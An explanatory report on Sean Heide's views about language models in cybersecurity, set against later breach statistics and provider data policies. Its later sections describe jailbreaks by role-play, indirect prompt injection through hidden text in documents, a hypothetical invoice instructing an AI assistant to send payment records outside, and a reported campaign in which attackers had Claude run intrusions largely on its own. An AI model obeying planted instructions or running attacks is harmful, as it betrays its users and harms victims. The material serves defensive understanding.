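# Sean Heide's public views on misuse of language models and on how companies should govern generative AI

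## Who Sean Heide is and what he has said in public

Sean Heide is a former US Navy intelligence analyst who became technical research director at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a membership body that publishes security guidance and runs an assurance programme for cloud and AI services. In 2023 he co-wrote CSA's first paper on ChatGPT and gave two interviews about how such programs affect security. He thinks language models help attackers but help defenders more. He also thinks people should check the models' output and be careful about what data they enter, and that companies still need ordinary controls on passwords, access and logging.

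That last point is an inference from separate answers in one conversation. Heide recommended ordinary controls when discussing cloud services, and he talked about AI in answer to other questions. Nobody asked him whether those controls would work against attackers who use AI, and he did not say.

### Language models and prompts

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or code in response to written requests. During training, the program predicts the next word in a piece of text, and repeats this millions of times until its predictions form grammatical and sensible replies. This description roughly follows the answer ChatGPT gave on 8 March 2023 when Seifried, Heide and colleagues (2023) asked it to explain itself to people with a little technical background. They print the answer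 in *ChatGPT的安全影响*, the Chinese edition of CSA's paper.

A prompt is the text a user gives to the model, including instructions and any accompanying documents. One prompt in the paper is simply a question about what "T1059.001" is. ChatGPT correctly answered that it is an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and that it covers malicious commands run through PowerShell, a Windows tool for administrators. The follow-up prompt was a request for a link to the entry, so that a reader could compare the answer with the catalogue.

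A program that predicts likely next words can produce false statements. Seifried and colleagues compared the ChatGPT of early 2023 to an intern who was keen to help but sometimes lacked expertise. It often got hashes wrong (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or a text), and it sometimes left out lines that a Python script needs to run. A badly worded question could also skew a summary. Heide's insistence on checking comes from this period and from faults like these.

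### Career

Heide told Streetman (2023), in *Cyber Threats to the Technology Sector*, that he spent eight years in the Navy as an expeditionary warfare intelligence analyst, moved into computer security through college and joined CSA in mid-2018. Both his degrees are from Colorado State University, the second a master's in information technology management and cyber security, according to Goldin (2024), in *Cloud Security Alliance Technical Research Director Joins the BIZDEVOPS Blog*. His background is in security rather than machine learning, and he talks about language models as a practitioner who has tried them. He told Streetman that ChatGPT had written Python scripts for him and produced firewall rules in under twenty seconds.

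CSA's Top Threats series, which ranks cloud security problems by surveying people in the field, seems to have shaped his views most. It was one of the first projects he encountered at CSA, and he later led an edition. The roughly 700 experts surveyed for the 2022 report ranked identity and access management (IAM) as their top concern. IAM is the set of rules and systems that control who can use which system, with what rights and for how long. Heide said in 2023 that IAM had "stayed at the top of everyone's lists", and later editions have mostly supported this. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) polled more than 500 experts on 28 issues, and IAM fell to second place behind misconfiguration. It was first again in 2026, according to Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026). Because these surveys measure security professionals' concerns and not the number of break-ins, a high rank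 is weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

Heide saw language models as part of this older problem. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to make someone reveal credentials, open a harmful file or follow a harmful link. It matters to him largely because, once an employee clicks, the attacker can get onto the machine and find the passwords stored there. On that view, a program that writes better phishing messages makes a familiar problem worse, and the familiar remedies still apply.

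He also worked on enterprise architecture at CSA, which is how a company's systems fit together, and on guidance for chief information security officers. This work helps explain why his advice is much more about roles, contracts and questionnaires than about how models work internally.

He was technical research director at the time of both 2023 interviews, and the Cloud Security Alliance still used that title for him in August 2024, as did Goldin that September. In spring 2025, the page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* listed him among the leaders of a working group without a job title, but gave one for the colleague listed next to him. The organisation's current staff list, *CSA Staff*, does not include him.

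### The Cloud Security Alliance

Jim Reavis launched CSA in 2009 and is still its chief executive. It is a non-profit trade association rather than a charity, and ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance*, a collection of its tax filings, classes it as a business league. CSA took in $9.37 million in 2023, about 90% of it from the services it provides and none from donations. In 2024 it had 57 employees, its revenue fell to $8.8 million and it lost about $690,000, according to Siviq's *Cloud Security Alliance*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Form 990* for 2019 shows that membership brought in $2.19 million of that year's $5.42 million in revenue, and a certificate of cloud security knowledge brought in $1.24 million.

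So companies and individuals who want cloud security guidance, or a credential in it, pay for much of the work. Heide was recommending his employer's material when he advised Streetman's listeners to send their vendors CSA's standard questionnaire and to study CSA's model for dividing security duties between a cloud provider and its customer. That is a small reason for caution, though the advice may be good and he named Microsoft's model alongside CSA's.

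Volunteers write most papers published by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA). The organisation's *CSA Research* describes them as subject experts who volunteer for working groups, and calls the results "vendor-neutral and consensus driven". Anyone may join a group. According to the *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026), staff and the relevant working group first vet a proposal. Advisory groups then approve a plan, and the working group spends four to twelve months on a draft. The draft then goes through one to three months of "peer review", which here means comments from group members, CSA's advisers and any interested member of the public, rather than the refereeing used by academic journals. CSA may also look for a sponsor at this stage, before it edits and publishes the paper.

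Staff members keep the process moving. From November 2023, invitations to the responsibilities group's fortnightly calls went out in Heide's name, as did those for a second group, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance & Compliance*, which other people led by spring 2025. A paper produced through months of such calls is a consensus document, so its sentences can't safely be attributed to any one participant, least of all to the person who scheduled the meetings.

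### His own words

Heide's fullest statement on language models is a May 2023 interview in Route Fifty, *ChatGPT can rapidly build solutions for network defense*, which the freelance writer Stephanie Kanowitz wrote for readers in government agencies. He praised how quickly ChatGPT writes code and suggested uses outside security, such as comparing policies, answering the public's questions and training staff. He also called its scripts "almost accurate" and warned that "the potential for inaccuracy is actually very high". These remarks are in tension, since an almost accurate script can still fail when someone relies on it. His answer was that agencies need checks and balances, but the article includes nothing from him on who should do the checking or how.

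Kanowitz's article moves back and forth between Heide's words and those of the ChatGPT paper, so the two are easy to confuse. The advice to keep personal and sensitive information out of ChatGPT comes from the paper. Heide did say that users must be "very careful with the data you're feeding it", but in Kanowitz's account he was concerned about the accuracy of the results, not confidentiality. Kanowitz, not Heide, describes ChatGPT as an "open source tool", which is incorrect.

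His other interview is an episode of a podcast by Splunk, a company that sells security software. Splunk's page for the episode is dated 15 December 2023, but The Security Detail's *Cloud Security* (2023) shows that it first came out on 20 September. Splunk made the transcript automatically, and it contains errors such as "fished" for "phished", so quotations from it may be off by a word or two. Most of the conversation is about the cloud. Heide brought up language models himself when Streetman asked about phishing, which he expected to remain the main route of attack. She then asked about network defence, and he called that the "stronger use case".

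Heide gave no figures for these claims in either interview. He said he had seen malicious applications use language models, but he named none. He was an informed person giving his judgement a few months after a new tool appeared, and most of the evidence for that judgement has to come from other sources.

After September 2023 Heide spoke mainly about cloud threats. When the 2024 Top Threats report came out, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) quoted him on the value of knowing where to focus resources. The report forecast that attackers would use AI more, but his quoted sentence did not mention this. He also discussed the Top Threats series in Techstrong TV's *Top Threats to Cloud Computing with Sean Heide* (2024) and in an undated webinar, *Navigating the Top Cloud Threats*. A short profile announcing that he had joined a DEVOPSdigest blog in September 2024 contains none of his views. He did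 not take part in *ChatGPT Security Implications*, CSA's webinar on the subject of the ChatGPT paper, where Yeoh, Bregg and colleagues spoke.

### "Security Implications of ChatGPT"

The paper that Heide co-wrote began as an idea of his chief executive. On 31 January 2023 Reavis (2023), in *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity*, proposed that CSA put together a white paper "in short order" and divided the subject into four parts:

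1. how malicious actors can use ChatGPT for new and improved attacks;
2. how defenders can use it in their security programmes;
3. how someone can attack ChatGPT directly, to make it give wrong or otherwise bad results;
4. how a business can use it securely.

Reavis added that he had asked ChatGPT to write a first version for fun. The division remained in the finished paper, so Heide is not responsible for it.

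The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023) on 24 April 2023 at the RSA Conference, a security industry gathering in San Francisco, although Route Fifty gives the date as 23 April. The release came twelve weeks after Reavis's proposal. This was quick, even if the rules were looser in 2023, since the stages CSA now prescribes add up to at least eight months. CSA called the paper a "release candidate", a version that might still change, and its download page carries a version dated 2 August.

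On that page CSA credits nine people: Kurt Seifried, Heide, Vishwas Manral, Bogdan Filip, Walter Dula, Eric E. Cohen, Billy Toney, Suptrotik Ghose and Marina Bregkou. The Chinese edition adds a tenth, Lars Ruddigkeit of Microsoft. CSA's Chinese branch marked its edition as a candidate version, so the two lists may come from different stages of the text. Heide is second on both lists, and he is one of only three authors whose contact addresses appear in the Chinese edition. This suggests that he did a large share of the work, but the chapters are unsigned.

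In the paper's Chinese edition, the uses for defenders fill about seventeen pages and thirteen headings, from explaining security patches to writing search queries. The uses for attackers take up seven pages and five headings. Attacks on ChatGPT itself get five pages, and secure use by businesses gets two or three. This emphasis matches Heide's belief that defenders gain more, though a long list of possible uses does not measure how much each side gains. The interviews are not independent support for the paper either. His example for Route Fifty, a script to find suspicious logins within thirty minutes of a phishing email, is also a worked example in the paper.

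The chapter for businesses is deliberately thin. Passages that appear in OODA Loop's *The Cybersecurity Implications of ChatGPT and Enabling Secure Enterprise Use* (2023) include six general recommendations, a statement that the chapter would not go into the details of company policy, and a promise of a follow-up.

CSA later published a series on who in a company should be responsible for AI security. Heide helped lead the working group behind it. The group's reports include one on governance and compliance, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) released in October of that year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Working Groups* now lists the group as inactive. The series is good evidence of what the group agreed on, but only indirect evidence of Heide's own views.

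### Subjects on which he has said little

The most important of them is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Heide and his co-authors devoted a chapter to attacks through malicious prompts, and in the extracts that OODA Loop printed, they listed prompt injection first among worrying future attacks. Heide did not raise it in either interview.

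He has not spoken about shadow AI by name either, meaning AI tools that people use at work without the security team's approval or knowledge. He came close when he told Streetman about departments that buy a cloud service without telling the security team and then leave its unsafe default settings in place. An employee who pastes company documents into an unapproved chatbot poses a similar problem, but Heide did not make that comparison.

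Heide also doesn't discuss AI-specific laws or AI agents in either interview. Agents are language models that act through other software instead of only answering questions. In 2023 he was talking about a program that wrote a script for a person to run.

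## How attackers and defenders use language models

Heide told Streetman in 2023 that phishing would remain the "number one vector" and that attackers were already working faster with language models. He said automated calls with faked voices would come next, but that language models were more useful for defence than for attack. He was right about speed and faked voices. His claim about phishing holds in cloud computing but was doubtful elsewhere even when he made it, and the evidence on defenders is too mixed to show whether he was right about defence.

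### What a model changes about phishing

Phishers used to choose between volume and quality. They could send a generic message to a million addresses for almost nothing, but many people would spot it. A message to one finance director, with the right names and a plausible reason for writing, worked better but took hours to research and write. Language models cut that time enough for phishers to send tailored messages in bulk.

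It also removes the bad grammar that gave many of these messages away. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers using models to match the tone of a target's organisation or the local language. APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, gave Google's model Gemini a target's biography and used the model to work out a persona or story likely to get a reply. Attackers can also have a model keep up a friendly exchange over several messages before they send anything harmful.

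Better grammar doesn't remove every sign of a fraudulent email. In Heide's own example, he distrusted an emailed PDF that appeared to be a payment request from the US tax agency, sent through the software company Intuit, because he saw no reason for the agency to use Intuit. Models also help attackers do the research that can make such a story more plausible. In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers asking models to map who works for whom in the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies.

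The ChatGPT paper anticipated most of this. It covers gathering information about a target, mapping its systems, finding flaws in its code, phishing, and writing polymorphic code, malicious code that changes its form so that security software doesn't recognise it. The Cloud Security Alliance rated polymorphic code the highest risk in its slides on the paper. It rated phishing as high in likelihood but low in impact, which is a little odd given Heide's emphasis on it. Its least accurate rating was a low likelihood for reconnaissance, since Google's analysts now find that attackers use models most often for research and troubleshooting.

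### How intruders get in

Three large collections of cases can be used to check the phishing forecast. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from the year to autumn 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The trade news site SecurityWeek gives separate figures for Mandiant's cloud cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents that the security company's Unit 42 team handled in 2025.

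| Cases | Began with a software flaw | Began with phishing or similar deception |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 31% | 16% phishing, 6% pretexting (an invented story that wins the victim's trust) |
| Kutscher, all Mandiant cases | 32% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| SecurityWeek, Mandiant cloud cases | 6% | 23% by voice, 15% by email |
| Palo Alto Networks | 22% | 22% phishing |

Phishing clearly leads only in the cloud cases, so the forecast deserves credit in Heide's own field. In Palo Alto Networks' cases, phishing alone is tied, but SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* puts all forms of social engineering at 33%, which would make deception the leader.

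The word "remain" is the problem, because software flaws have led Mandiant's cases for six years running and so were already ahead in 2023. Stolen credentials led Verizon's series until this year, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Heide could fairly answer that many stolen passwords were phished. Adding Verizon's 13% for credential abuse to its figures for phishing and pretexting gives 35%, slightly more than for software flaws. But that total is generous, because it includes passwords that attackers stole with malware, guessed or bought.

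Slow patching seems a better explanation than AI for why software flaws were the top entry point for breaches in this period. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, leans towards AI as the explanation, stating that attackers with AI now exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But Help Net Security points out that the breach data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, and blames slow patching. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

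### Faster malicious work

Since 2023, companies that run language models have published many examples of malicious use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had sought help building attack tools, nearly always malware. Only 6.5% had used a model to move through a network after breaking in. Between the first and second halves of that period, phishing became less common and the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also devised the rating and included only accounts it had enough information about.

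Most of the malware does familiar things. Verizon, which used some of Anthropic's data, found that the typical AI-assisted tool performed a function that already had 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% involved a technique with one known example or none. This fits Heide's claim, which was about pace, not new kinds of attack.

It is harder to say whether the pace shows up in real intrusions. In the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases, attackers removed data within 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. The company links this to AI, but criminals have also reorganised. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group breaking in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools in advance, which doesn't require a language model. Kutscher also wrote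 that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

Attackers sometimes use language models for very basic help. In one Palo Alto Networks case, a thief had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for extorting money with it. A model wrote the plan, with deadlines and pressure tactics, and the thief recorded the threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script off a screen.

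The evidence of misuse has become more serious over the past year. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, described the first malware Google had seen using a language model to generate commands during a live operation, by a group working for the Russian government. In February 2026, Google's analysts still saw no breakthrough by state-backed groups. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found criminals with a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and had high confidence that a model had helped them find and exploit it. The attack bypassed the second step of a login but needed a valid password first, so it still relied on stolen credentials.

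In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that both criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. On 16 November, Google announced in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Google was also promoting its AI security product in that post, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. But at least one case is well described. Guru and colleagues recount an espionage campaign, first reported in November 2025, in which the attackers set up Claude to carry out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft largely on its own. This goes well beyond the use Heide had been discussing, in which people work faster with a model's help.

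### Calls with faked voices

Heide predicted that attackers would fake voices and that an automated system would run the calls. Attackers were already faking voices. PurePC's *Klonowanie głosu w przestępczości wymierzonej w firmy* (2026), a Polish survey of voice cloning in crimes against companies, starts with a case from 2019 and goes on to cases involving the engineering firm Arup, the carmaker Ferrari and the advertising group WPP.

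Recent reports suggest that the sums have become very large. CaraComp's *Deepfake Attack* (2026) attributes a €95 million loss at the bank Fideuram to a call with a cloned voice. In November, CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026) reported charges against three men over an alleged $129 million fraud that used imitations of real executives. CaraComp sells face recognition software and is a weak source for either figure. Private individuals are targets too. Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026) tells the story of one mother.

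Email phishing fell from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025 while voice phishing surged, but these figures don't show how many of the calls used cloned voices. Much of the increase comes from criminal groups that call a company's IT help desk and persuade staff to let them past its login checks, which a caller can do without any software. Verizon found that voice and text lures had a median success rate 40% higher than email in simulated attacks, though its chart of those lures covers only 35 campaigns.

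The part of Heide's forecast about automation is still unconfirmed. A cloned voice isn't proof that a machine held the conversation, since a person can type the words or speak through the clone. The closest evidence is written phishing in which a model handles the replies. Adding a synthetic voice to that seems a short step, so Heide may well prove right.

### The Top Threats reports of 2024 and 2026

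The Cloud Security Alliance's surveys of security professionals moved slowly in the direction Heide had described. None of the eleven threats in its *Top Threats to Cloud Computing 2024* concerns AI, which the report mentions only as a future trend, according to Help Net Security's *Misconfigurations and IAM weaknesses top cloud security concerns*.

Two years later, "AI-Enhanced Attacks" entered the list in second place and "AI System Compromise" in sixth, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release of 13 August, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026). The first means attackers using AI to improve or automate what they do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top Threats to Cloud Computing Survey Report 2026* (2026) defines the second as covering the manipulation or abuse of a company's own models, data and agents. More than 500 experts chose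 from a shortlist of 23 issues.

System vulnerabilities ranked last of the eleven, down from eighth. This agrees with Mandiant's cloud cases, where software flaws accounted for only 6%, though it seems at odds with Verizon's 31%. The experts may be right about their own field. Neither list has a separate entry for phishing, so the surveys can't confirm that part of Heide's forecast.

### What Heide would have defenders do

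In most of the defensive uses Heide describes, a person states a result in ordinary words and the model translates it into a technical language. His main example for Streetman was a firewall rule, an instruction about which network traffic to let through. Someone who doesn't know Microsoft's security product well can say what the rule should do and get the rule back in the right format. He thought this would help most when a specialist in one area of security has to work in another.

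Heide also told Route Fifty that ChatGPT could adapt an existing script to a state or local government's compliance rules, or translate a script into another programming language. He said it could look for vulnerabilities and explain how to reduce the risk from them, and could compare an agency's policies and point out their successes and faults. He likened the tool to a full-time analyst who costs far less.

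Finding vulnerabilities was the weakest of these uses in 2023. ChatGPT's training information then ended in 2021, so it had no information about a flaw discovered in 2022 unless the user described it in the prompt. Heide acknowledged the general problem, calling the output "a compilation of older material". Old information is much less of a problem when translating a script, because programming languages change slowly and the user supplies the original.

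### The thirty-minute script

In Heide's most detailed example, some employees have opened a phishing email, and the security team doesn't know whether anyone clicked the link. He suggested asking ChatGPT for a script that finds logons within 30 minutes of the email's arrival.

Such a script needs records of who received the email and when, and of who logged on and when. It matches the two by account name and keeps every logon that came no more than 30 minutes after the email. The result is a list of logons for someone to investigate, because a match doesn't prove that a logon was malicious.

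A hypothetical example shows how much the script's results depend on the 30-minute window. A phishing email reaches 200 employees at 9:00 on a Monday, and 12 of them type their passwords into a fake login page. The attacker logs on to 4 of these accounts by 9:30, to 5 more that afternoon and to the last 3 on Thursday. Between 9:00 and 9:30, 120 employees also log on to start work. The script lists 124 logons, of which 120 are harmless, and misses 8 of the 12 stolen accounts.

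A 24-hour window would catch 9 of the 12, but it might also include 380 ordinary logons. Suppose the team then keeps only logons from devices that the account has never used before, and this removes all but 20 of the harmless ones. That leaves 29 logons, which someone can check in a morning. The Thursday logons are still missing, so it would be safer to reset the passwords of everyone who opened the email.

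Late logons like these are realistic. Heide's script starts timing when the email arrives, and plenty of people read their email hours later. Criminals also package and sell stolen passwords. Among ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked beforehand, half had the leak within 95 days of the attack, according to Help Net Security, so delays of weeks are possible. An attacker who steals the small file that keeps a user logged in may not need a new logon.

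### Checking a script one cannot read

Heide told Streetman that the days of "having to understand coding languages" were "long gone", and shortly afterwards that "you should still always verify the information". It isn't clear who should verify a script that the user can't read. The ChatGPT paper has the same problem. In its conclusion, which OODA Loop reprinted, Seifried, Heide and their co-authors wrote that ChatGPT gives meaningful results "even with minimal user expertise", but that users must be able to evaluate its output critically. They also mentioned a possible loss of skills, which would leave fewer people able to check the output.

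People can check what a program does without reading its code. A team could run the logon script on records from an old phishing incident whose victims it already knows. If the script finds only 4 of 12 victims, the team knows something is wrong. A colleague who knows the language can also review the script before anyone relies on it. The team can give the script permission to read records but not change them, so that a mistake can't lock anyone out or delete anything.

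This supports much of Heide's position, but not all of it, especially if he meant experts who know what a firewall should do but not how to write the rule. If the email records use local time and the logon records use universal time, a script that ignores the difference would search the wrong hours in New York. It might then return an empty list, which a worried team could easily find reassuring. Limited permissions would not prevent this kind of error. A test on old records would catch it, but only if someone thinks to run one and knows what the result should be. So the user doesn't need to know the programming language but does need to know how logons work, and somebody on the team should still be able to read the code.

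### Whether defenders gain more

Heide argues that language models help defenders because they are fast and can assist with many tasks. Attackers get the same benefits, and they can tolerate more errors. A phisher loses almost nothing if one message in ten is nonsense, but one bad firewall rule can cut off a whole office or leave a gap that nobody notices.

Heide could have made a better argument for his conclusion. Defenders can give a model their own source code and logs, which outsiders usually lack, and a flaw they fix is closed to every attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google already uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Developers can also favour defenders. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic blocks some malicious requests on its most capable models and runs a verification programme so that legitimate defenders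 can keep working. Attackers get round these barriers with false stories, anonymous access and batches of new accounts, but the barriers still make misuse somewhat harder.

Kutscher reports that organisations were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43%. But the median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

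Heide's examples are about writing things quickly, but the patching figures suggest that defenders lose much of their time deciding which of many flaws to fix first and installing the fixes everywhere. Palo Alto Networks found that preventable gaps, such as missing controls and excessive access rights, contributed to more than 90% of the incidents it handled. A model can help find those gaps, but the organisation still has to close them. Until models speed up that work too, Heide's claim that defenders gain more remains a reasonable but unproven hope.

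## Data, prompts and unapproved tools inside a company

A company also faces risks when its own staff use language models. Employees may type in confidential data, act on a wrong answer, or have a model read a document that contains hidden instructions, and they may do so with a tool the security team doesn't know about. Heide's most useful advice on these risks concerns suppliers and access, and he gave it while talking about cloud services. The ChatGPT paper's advice on confidential data still suits personal accounts but is too strict for many business ones. Heide and his co-authors understood why hidden instructions work, but most of the protections they recommended don't stop a model from following those instructions.

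### Confidential data

Data leakage means that confidential information reaches people or systems that should not have it. Heide and his co-authors wanted personal and sensitive information kept out of ChatGPT because OpenAI used people's inputs to improve its models. They pointed out in the Cloud Security Alliance paper that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT to learn from its users and had not built it for companies.

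A document pasted into a chatbot can leak even if the provider doesn't train on it. If an employee pastes in a draft contract and the provider trains on it, a later model might repeat parts of it to a stranger. If the provider only stores the contract, the provider's staff might read it, or someone might steal the employee's password and find it in the chat history. A fault in the service could also show it to another customer.

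In 2023 people worried most that models would be trained on users' prompts, sometimes on thin evidence. Code42, which sells software for detecting data loss, warned in *Is Your Data Leaking via ChatGPT?* (2023) that one person's input might become another's output. Its example was Amazon, which restricted ChatGPT in January 2023 after finding answers that resembled internal data. But Code42 also noted that ChatGPT's initial training data only went up to 2021, before the public could use ChatGPT. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that employees' prompts had leaked.

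What happens to a prompt now depends on the account used to send it. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Covered Models* and three OpenAI documents: *How your data is used to improve model performance*, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and a guide to its business plans.

| Service | Does the provider train on inputs? | How long does it store them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | It may, unless the user opts out | OpenAI keeps some data |
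| ChatGPT Business | Not by default | Until the user deletes the chat |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes the chat, or for a period the employer sets (at least 90 days) |
| OpenAI's programming interface with zero data retention | Only if the customer opts in | Not after answering, except for images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Claude Fable 5.2, business customers | Only with permission | At least 30 days by default |

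So the paper's reason for caution no longer applies to most business accounts, although a contract or privacy law may still forbid employees to share certain data. That reason still applies to personal accounts, including paid ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) confirms that zero retention doesn't cover the Plus and Pro plans.

Storage has become the harder question, because providers also use stored prompts to catch attackers. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then discarding it misses them. Many customers in regulated industries objected to the rule. Anthropic is now introducing a system that keeps the records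 in the customer's own cloud account, and it allows some customers zero retention in the meantime. OpenAI has been testing a similar system that warns OpenAI's staff without showing them the conversation.

This trade-off existed in some form by 2023, when Heide and his co-authors reported that Microsoft kept prompts for 30 days to investigate misuse of its OpenAI service and that customers in regulated industries could apply to opt out.

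A business account also lets the employer see more of what staff type into a chatbot. Anthropic says companies on Claude's business plans can access and export their users' conversations. That helps a company investigate a leak, but staff should know about it before they ask the chatbot about something private, such as a medical problem.

### Wrong answers

Heide proposed checks and balances to address inaccuracy. Someone has to compare a written answer with a source, because a team can't test it by running it on old records, as it could with a script.

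One example in the ChatGPT paper shows how easily people skip this step. Someone gave ChatGPT the web address of the release notes for Corda Enterprise, a business software product, and asked whether they listed any security problems. ChatGPT answered yes and described four kinds of fix, such as upgrades to "several" outside software libraries, but it didn't name any library or identify any flaw by number. Heide and his co-authors presented this as evidence that ChatGPT can easily summarise web pages.

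ChatGPT may never have read the page. Heide told Route Fifty that anything newer than 2021 had to come from the prompt, and here the user had supplied only the page's address. ChatGPT could have produced the same plausible list from the words "release notes" and "security". Checking the page for the four fixes would settle the question, but it would take much of the time the summary was meant to save.

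Checking is even harder in one of the uses Heide proposed, answering the public's questions on government websites, because no official sees the answer before the citizen does. An agency would have to do most of its checking beforehand, for instance by limiting the chatbot to subjects for which staff have approved text, and then read a sample of conversations afterwards. Heide recommended this use without discussing the difficulty of checking the answers.

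### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the attacker types the prompt. The ChatGPT paper describes people who asked ChatGPT to play a character with fewer restrictions so that it would answer questions it normally refused. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file for another person's model to read.

Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes a demonstration of indirect prompt injection by a researcher named Bargury. A document that looked like a company's meeting policy contained instructions for ChatGPT in text that a person was unlikely to see. The victim asked only for a summary of a meeting.

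Such attacks work because a model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text. Heide and his co-authors pointed this out in 2023 and compared it with the standard design of computers, in which programs and data share the same memory. A user can mark off the data, or put it last with a note that it contains no instructions, but they doubted how well either method worked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the same explanation in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes such methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

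The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a form, such as a website's search box, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately. In the Cloud Security Alliance post that proposed the ChatGPT paper, Reavis had written that prompt injection reminded him of those attacks. The two are similar, but the comparison could mislead a company into expecting an equally reliable fix for prompt injection.

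#### Why encryption doesn't help

After explaining the mixture of instructions and data, Heide and his co-authors turned to the points at which someone could interfere with a conversation. They set four conditions for using ChatGPT safely:

1. the connection is encrypted, and each side can confirm who the other is;
2. the user's data and past conversations stay private;
3. the user's input arrives intact;
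4. the response comes back intact.

Most of the dangers they described under these headings involve fake ChatGPT apps or attackers who intercept messages between the user and the provider. Encryption is a good defense against interception because it scrambles messages so that attackers can't read them or change them unnoticed.

An injected instruction can already be in a file before it is sent. For example, an accounts clerk might receive an invoice containing a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to send recent payment records to an outside address. The clerk uploads the invoice and asks for the total. Encryption protects the file in transit but leaves the hidden instruction in place. The model reads it along with the clerk's request and may follow both. Encryption also protects the reply, which gives the clerk the correct total.

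Heide and his co-authors mentioned injection attacks under the third condition, so they had the right aim. But the measures they gave for protecting inputs were secure channels, strong login checks and care about what to type, none of which would have stopped the invoice.

#### How well defences work in 2026

Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives July results from a test of indirect attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%, respectively. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios where Opus 5 used a web browser. In September, Anthropic reported that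 Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the indirect test.

These rates are low, but attackers can send many documents. If a company's assistant read 1,000 malicious files and the single-attempt rates held, about 2 would succeed against Opus 5 and 31 against GPT-5.6 Sol. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reported an earlier, larger trial in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and none of the models was immune.

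Schneier considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general. The NCSC is slightly more cautious. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes its warning that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated". A company should therefore assume that an attack will occasionally work, and limit the harm it can do. According to The Record, the NCSC treats the danger as a "residual risk" to manage through design, building and operation. In the clerk's case, the company could deny the assistant access to payment records, or require a person to approve anything it sends outside. Both measures make the assistant less useful, so companies are tempted to skip them.

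The ChatGPT paper's advice on access is more limited. In the extracts printed by OODA Loop, Heide and his co-authors recommended restricting ChatGPT to authorised staff. The clerk was authorised, so that restriction would not prevent this attack, which depends on what records and functions the model itself can reach.

### Tools the security team doesn't know about

Heide's remarks on unapproved tools were about departments that buy their own cloud services. The unsafe settings he described to Streetman include keys stored in plain text and never replaced, and logs that nobody switches on or reads.

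Much of this applies to shadow AI. In an April 2023 Cloud Security Alliance press release, Reavis said that AI would spread as the cloud had and would mostly run on it. An unapproved chatbot, like an unapproved cloud service, has not gone through contract review, and the employee may keep the account after leaving the company. A personal ChatGPT account also has an unsafe default, since it allows training on the user's data until the user turns that setting off.

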